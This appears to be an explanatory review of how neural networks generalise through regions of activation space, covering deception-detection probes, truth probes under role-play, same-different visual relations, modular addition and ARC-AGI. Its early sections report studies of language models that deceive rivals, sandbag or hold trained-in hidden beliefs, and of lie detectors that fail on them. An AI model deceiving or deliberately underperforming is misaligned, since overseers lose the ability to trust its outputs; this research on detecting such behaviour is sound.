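The most serious limitation is that the prompt states the number, so a probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. A joint probe in Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a stated number was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe at later layers reads something the model has computed. However, no model reliably deceived rivals in this version. When Jayabahu applied a probe from the stated-number version unchanged, it reached only 0.282, so the boundary found in one game did not work in the other.

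### Generalisation as the choice of a subspace

In the two-dimensional example, deleting the expectation coordinate would solve the problem. The training examples would then lie at 1 and −1 on a line, and any probe that separated them would have to use truth. Yoo and Skapars tried the equivalent on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). They trained probes to detect deception in role-play and tested them on insider trading and *sandbagging* (deliberately performing poorly).

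They described the activations by their *principal components*, the directions along which the role-play activations vary most. Starting from an empty set, they repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 components most improved the results on labelled test-domain examples, then checked the final set on held-out examples. They still fitted the probe's weights only to role-play data. They also had a language model describe each component and judge whether it was likely to generalise, without using any test examples.

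| AUROC of the probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play probe, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen with test-domain labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Role-play probe, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Probe trained on the test domain | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe trained on role-play examples came close to matching one trained on the test domain when it used only about 15 well-chosen components. This supports the wrong-boundary explanation, because the role-play examples were enough to find a boundary that worked elsewhere once the misleading components were removed. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set.

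Finding the right components without labels from the new setting is harder. The components the language model chose closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. A second insider trading test was uninformative because the original probe already reached 0.874. All the evidence comes from one layer of one model and one training set.

### When a conversation moves a statement

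A context can also build up gradually. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and recorded the activation. An ordinary truth probe reversed its ranking of the two answers after a user announced an "opposite day" on which every answer should be wrong. The researchers therefore trained a second probe on both ordinary and opposite-day conversations, so that it would identify the true answer in both.

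The second probe still failed in longer role-play. One conversation led the model to make claims about the spiritual power of chakras, and another led it to claim that it was conscious. By the end, the probe ranked false answers about these topics above true ones, though it still classified most general science questions correctly. The model's answers changed in a similar way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

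This pattern is hard to explain as a movement of the whole region, because particular statements crossed the boundary while general facts stayed on the correct side. In a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious, the relevant statements crossed back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories about similar subjects had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as the model playing a role, rather than as changes in what it knows.

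The probe may also have learned something close to "true according to the present speaker", which coincides with truth in its training conversations. The researchers fitted it only to general questions, so the results don't exclude a different boundary that would keep the chakra statements on their original side. A joint probe trained on several such conversations and tested on another would help show whether such a boundary exists.

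Changing the activations also has less predictable effects when the context changes. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras with no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, adding the same direction made "yes" less likely. The effect on the questions about consciousness stayed much the same.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured movement more directly. They told four models to support or reject a statement, and took the difference between the activations before a true answer and a false one. They repeated this with a relevant passage in the prompt. The two differences were nearly at right angles in early layers and more closely aligned in the middle layers, but never aligned exactly. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed the direction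 more than passages that agreed with it.

A change in this angle doesn't necessarily move the boundary between true and false. If the difference is (1, 1, 0) without the passage and (1, 0, 1) with it, the angle between them is 60°, but a probe that uses only the first coordinate works equally well in both cases. The measured differences also reflect the instruction to support or reject the statement, so they may include the model's preparation to follow that instruction.

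### Personas and hidden beliefs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing linear probes on models playing 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. They defined truth by the answers the model gives as an ordinary assistant, and kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same description of a character. Without that precaution, a probe could succeed by recognising the description instead of the lie.

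To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers built three tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **The character's belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Obedience:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it.

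Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. A new linear probe passed all three and separated true from false answers best when the model played a character. Its training data consisted of elementary facts and answers that conflicted with an instruction. The obedience test therefore partly resembled its training data, but the other two tests changed properties that the data was not designed to separate from truth. The new probe's success on those two tests is stronger evidence for a shared boundary than a joint probe's success in contexts included in its training data.

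Characters in a prompt don't change the model's weights, but further training does. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and checked those beliefs against the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. The drop is compatible with all three explanations, since further training could leave the region in place, move it or break it up.

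## Categories defined by a rule or a relation

Photographs of dogs look somewhat alike, but some categories have members with nothing visible in common. A pair of identical triangles and a pair of identical teapots are both examples of "same". The numeral 3, three raised fingers and three dots are all examples of "three". The numbers 2, 58 and 1,004 are all even. A network that extends labels to nearby inputs has no obvious way to recognize new members of such categories.

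### Why closeness gives no guide

Suppose each input is a pair of whole numbers from 1 to 9, and the category is "same". The pairs (1, 1) and (9, 9) both belong, though they are 11.3 apart, while (1, 2) is only 1 away from (1, 1) and doesn't belong. The nearest-prototype rule can't separate the "same" pairs from the "different" pairs, because the average of each group is (5, 5).

A hidden layer with two units, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), can solve the problem. It maps every "same" pair to (0, 0), while the two activations for any other pair add up to at least 1. The category is now a single point, so a relation can become a region if earlier layers make the right comparison.

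Training may find a comparison that is only roughly right. If the first unit computes ReLU(a − 0.98b) and the network answers "same" whenever the activations add up to less than 0.5, it makes no mistakes on the numbers from 1 to 9, so training data from that range would not reveal the error. But for the pair (100, 100) the activations add up to 2, and the network answers "different".

The coordinates matter too. On a number line, the numbers from 0 to 9 alternate between even and odd, so a network needs nine borders to separate them. In binary it needs only one, because the last digit shows whether a number is even or odd.

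### Early failures on "same" and "different"

Matthew Ricci, then at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine (2021) that sameness was about the simplest question about an image that doesn't depend on the image's features. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) trained nine convolutional networks on 23 problems about simple outlines. Such networks apply the same small sets of weights, or *filters*, at every position in an image. The networks did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position, such as whether the largest shape was in the middle. On the hardest problem, which involved mirror images, the best network was barely above chance after a million examples, whereas people had needed about six.

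The gap might have come from differences between the pictures used in the problems, so the researchers also tested two tasks on the same set of pictures. Each picture contained two small squares of random black and white pixels. One task was to say whether the squares were identical, and the other was to say whether they were arranged horizontally or vertically. Networks always learned the arrangement task quickly. On the sameness task, more than half of the training runs never rose above chance once the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million training images.

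Enlarging the squares from 3 to 7 pixels a side increased the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion but made little difference, so the networks can't have been memorising patterns. Ricci and colleagues suggest that they learned "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one part of the picture from another. Each template works for only one relative arrangement of the squares. Two squares 4 pixels wide have about 6,400 relative arrangements in a picture 60 pixels wide and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide, which would explain why larger pictures were harder. It doesn't explain why accuracy also fell when the pictures contained more squares.

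According to *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning*, ResNets exceeded 99% accuracy on a basic same-different problem on which the shallower AlexNet performed at chance. But this success didn't carry over to other kinds of shapes. In tests described in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), networks trained on closed outlines usually judged similar outlines correctly but misjudged pairs of lines or arrows. Puebla and Bowers (2022), who ran those tests, concluded in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* that the same-different relation was beyond current deep convolutional networks.

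### Success with pretrained transformers

That conclusion was too broad if it meant neural networks in general. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which can compare any two parts of a picture from its first layer on. Some versions started from random weights, and others were pretrained, some with CLIP, which had trained them to match 400 million images with their captions.

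The researchers fine-tuned each network on 6,400 pictures of paired objects and tested it on pairs of objects it had never seen. With random starting weights, both networks stayed at chance (50%) on closed squiggles. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs for the transformer with CLIP pretraining.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographs of objects |
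|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of objects | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Training on squiggles worked best, probably because squiggles differ only in shape. A network trained on coloured objects can compare colours instead, which fails on images without colour. The ResNet with the same pretraining also transferred, but less well. After training on squiggles, it scored between 82% and 87% on the other three sets.

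The transformer's final layer is a linear classifier. After training on squiggles, its single flat boundary put nearly all the matching squiggles and matching photographs on the same side, so inputs that look nothing alike shared a convex decision region. The transformers with CLIP pretraining also scored 80% to 90% on realistic scenes in which two copies of an object differed in rotation and lighting, so they weren't just checking whether pixels matched.

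The training examples didn't fully determine what the network learned. One of the five runs on squiggles generalised much worse than the others. In another experiment, one transformer with CLIP pretraining was trained on coloured shapes and another on plain grey ones. Both were 100% accurate on new shapes like those in their training. Tartaglini and colleagues then tested them on pairs with the same colour and texture but different shapes. The network trained on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as "same", and the one trained on grey shapes classified 2% that way. The region for "same" depended on different properties in the two networks, much as the "wolf" region in the earlier example depended on snow.

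It is unclear why pretraining helped. The number and variety of CLIP's images may have mattered, and captions with phrases such as "two of" may have taught the relation directly. Convolutional networks may also have needed different training rather than a different design. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports success with meta-learning, which trains a network to learn many related tasks.

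### Rules without shared features

A small network can extend a rule to completely unfamiliar elements if its design has the right symmetry. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) showed this with two problems that the psychologist Gary Marcus had posed in the 1990s as challenges to neural networks.

The first was the *identity function*, which copies its input. The inputs were five-digit binary numbers. All 16 training examples were even, so their last digit was always 0, and all 16 test examples were odd. A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, copied all the even numbers but only 12% of the odd ones. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input was always 0 during training, so its weights kept their random starting values.

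A convolutional network copied every odd number correctly. It used the same weights at all five positions, so what it learned from a 1 in the fourth position also applied to a 1 in the fifth. Sharing weights would also prevent the earlier error with (100, 100), because a unit that multiplies both numbers by the same weight before subtracting gives zero for every matching pair.

In the second problem, the networks had to distinguish ABA sequences such as "ga ti ga" from ABB sequences such as "ga ti ti". The test used new words, and each word had its own input units, so the test sequences shared no active inputs with the training sequences. The fully connected network scored 45%, about chance, and the convolutional network scored 100%.

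The convolutional network applied the same filters to each word's record, which marked the positions where that word occurred. In "wo fe wo", the record for "wo" is 101 and the record for "fe" is 010. In "ga ti ga", the records for "ga" and "ti" are also 101 and 010. The network then kept only the strongest response to each filter, whichever word had produced it. Both sequences therefore map to the same point in activation space, although they have nothing in common in input space.

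This disproves the claim that generalisation in neural networks always requires shared features in the input. But Mitchell and Bowers knew which symmetry each problem needed and built it in. Learning the symmetry from examples is harder. The second test also used only four sequences.

### Whether three is the same across pictures

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 image networks to see whether the change from two to three takes the same form in different kinds of picture. They distinguish three kinds of linear structure:

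- **Separability:** a flat boundary separates pictures of two from pictures of three.
- **A shared direction:** the step from a picture of two to a matching picture of three always points the same way, though its length can vary.
- **Additivity:** the step has the same direction and the same length every time.

A single line can separate twos from threes in both numerals and fingers even if the step from two to three has a different direction in each. Suppose the numerals 2 and 3 produce the activations (0, 0) and (2, 0), while two and three fingers produce (−1, 1) and (−1, 3). The line x + y = 1 separates the twos from the threes, but the step from two to three is (2, 0) for numerals and (0, 2) for fingers, and these are at right angles.

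The study tested whether a shared direction leads from the network's representations of two to those of three. Its pictures showed handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-generated spheres. Within each kind, the researchers paired pictures of two with similar pictures of three and averaged the vectors between their representations. They then measured the cosine between this average and individual vectors, either from the same kind of picture or from another. They counted a direction as present if the cosines were clearly higher than for random pairs of pictures.

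| Change | Direction present within one kind of picture | Direction carries over to another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |

The changes that carried over best had visible features in common. A dog has much the same outline in a photograph as in a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands, but three fingers and the numeral 3 share no such feature.

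Results also varied by model. In a transformer trained on category labels, 8 of the 12 comparisons between kinds of picture were no better than chance for "two to three". In a CLIP model, all 12 were better than chance, but the cosines between kinds were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within a kind. Cosines this small can beat chance because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

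Individual steps vary, which lowers all these figures. Dividing a cosine between kinds by the corresponding cosine within a kind gives a rough estimate of the angle between the average directions. For dots and fingers in the CLIP model, the angle is about 81°, so the directions have little in common. For dots and spheres in SigLIP, a similar model, it is about 45°. Images of dots and images of spheres both show a number of objects, so they may share more visible features.

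Even a perfectly shared direction would not show that "three" occupies a single region. If numerals for two and three lie at 0 and 1 along the direction, while fingers lie at 5 and 6, the step is the same, but no single threshold separates twos from threes in both kinds of picture. When Sonthalia and colleagues used a direction from one kind of picture to classify another, they first used five labelled examples of each number to locate the midpoint of the new pictures. Classification was more accurate in models whose directions agreed better. This result supports a common direction in those models, but the threes could still occupy a separate region for each kind of picture.

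### Addition on a circle

In arithmetic modulo 5, only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 3 + 4 = 2. The pairs that add up to 2 are (0, 2), (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Each number from 0 to 4 appears once in first place and once in second place, and the same is true for every other sum. Knowing only one of the two numbers therefore doesn't help to predict their sum.

The task is simple if the five numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, with each number k at an angle of 72k°. Adding 4 then means rotating by 4 × 72°, or 288°. Rotating from 3, at 216°, gives 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. The same rotation adds 4 to every number, so someone who knows it can work out sums they haven't seen.

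Neural collapse would instead put the five answers at the corners of a simplex, all equally far apart. The table compares the two arrangements when every point is 1 unit from the centre.

| | Circle | Five equally separated clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2 | 4 |
| Distance from 0 to 1 | 1.18 | 1.58 |
| Distance from 0 to 2 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Orderings of the numbers that leave all distances unchanged | 10 | 120 |
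| Probability of the right answer | 43% | 47% |
| Penalty on the weights | 3.16 | 4.47 |

The distances between the five clusters are the same in all 120 orderings, so the arrangement doesn't encode which number follows which. The circle preserves that order but makes the answers slightly less certain.

Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, studied how a small ReLU network represented numbers as it learned addition modulo 97. Both the vectors for the input numbers and the final layer's weights settled onto circles in two dimensions, whereas neural collapse would use 96. Networks that learn this task often answer the training sums correctly long before they can answer new ones. Tan and colleagues argue that the final layer's weights form a circle first, and that the network generalises only after the input vectors line up with it.

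They explain the circle as a trade-off between separating the answers and keeping the weights simple. The penalty in the table is the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which favours arrangements with few dimensions. Weight decay has the same effect when the matrix is a product of two others. Modulo 5, the circle raises the classification loss by about 0.08 and lowers the penalty by 1.31, so it gives a lower total whenever the penalty's strength is above about 0.06. Modulo 97, it raises the loss by 0.236 and lowers the penalty by 82.57, so the threshold falls to about 0.003. Tan and colleagues prove that, at a fixed scale, the increase in loss approaches a constant as the number of answers grows, while the reduction in the penalty keeps growing.

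The fixed scale seriously limits the calculation. With 97 answers and vectors of length 1, the probability of the right answer is only about 2% on the circle and 3% with separate clusters. A network needs much larger activations to give the right answer a high probability, especially on the circle, where neighbouring answers are 3.7° apart. The calculation shows why training could produce a circle instead of separate clusters, but the circles in trained networks are better evidence that it does.

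The account of how the network adds is also simplified. Tan and colleagues approximate the combined activation as the sum of the two input vectors, which points midway between them if they are equally long. The midpoint gives the answer only if each input number k sits at twice its usual angle, or 144k°. Modulo 5, this puts 3 at 72° and 4 at 216°, and their midpoint is 144°, the correct position for the answer, 2. But 0 is at 0° and 2 is at 288°, so their sum points to 324°, opposite the right answer. This happens for 10 of the 25 pairs, so a network that answers all 25 correctly has to do more than add the vectors.

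Modular addition still supports part of the region view. All the pairs with the same sum can end up in one wedge of the circle, even though they look unrelated as inputs. But the wedge is useful because of its place in a structure that matches the task, and tight, well-separated clusters alone would not provide that structure.

### Chollet's argument about programs

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, gives a general argument against relying on geometry in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. A neural network is a chain of continuous transformations, so it generalises by interpolating between training examples. This suits perception, where similar inputs usually need similar answers, but not exact procedures such as addition, where 4,998 + 1 changes one digit and 4,999 + 1 changes four. On this view, a network trained on many sums will learn an approximation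 that keeps making mistakes, whereas a short program adds correctly every time.

Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. "Value-centric" generalisation means comparing things by distance, as the nearest-prototype rule does, while "program-centric" generalisation means looking for exactly the same structure in different things. He thinks intelligence needs both and that deep learning provides almost no program-centric generalisation.

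A continuous function can carry out an exact procedure. In column addition, a column carries a 1 if its total is 10 or more. The function ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10) is continuous, yet it gives exactly 0 for every whole-number total s up to 9 and exactly 1 for every total from 10 up. Chollet accepts that networks can imitate discrete programs to some extent. His stronger point is that training may need enormous amounts of data to find the right weights, or may not find them at all. The network that classified (100, 100) as "different" had this problem. Mitchell and Bowers's networks avoided it only because people had supplied the symmetry.

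A fixed network also performs a fixed number of steps. A network with enough units to add four-digit numbers can't add forty-digit numbers in the same way, while a program can repeat its carrying step for every digit.

### What the ARC-AGI results test

ARC-AGI measures whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the original version, each puzzle shows three or four pairs of coloured grids. The solver infers how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then applies the rule to a new grid. Chollet reports that the scores of language models without extra reasoning rose from 0% to only about 10% between 2019 and 2025, while the models grew roughly 50,000-fold. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle. Chollet took this as support for his view, since systems that adapt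 during the test do something that a single fixed mapping doesn't.

In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. People took an average of five minutes per puzzle. Chollet reports that o3 first scored in the low double digits at a reasonable cost, while language models without extra reasoning scored about 0%. These scores are for systems from early 2025, so they don't show whether later systems can solve the harder puzzles.

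o3's success on the original puzzles is evidence against the idea that systems built from neural networks can't handle unfamiliar rules. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's argument about a single pass through a network, because o3 reasoned over many steps. At each step, the model outputs a token, which becomes part of the input for the next step. Each token is discrete even though the calculation that produces it is continuous, and the growing text serves as a memory. A network that can handle one column of an addition could therefore add numbers of almost any length by writing down one digit at a time.

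A high score therefore doesn't show that a region of activation space encodes a puzzle's rule. The rule could be spread over many activations and a long written record. o3 scored higher on the original puzzles when it could use more computation on each one, which supports this possibility. To show that a region encodes a rule, researchers would have to find activations that group puzzles by rule despite differences in colour and shape, then move an activation from one group to another and check that the model applied the other rule.
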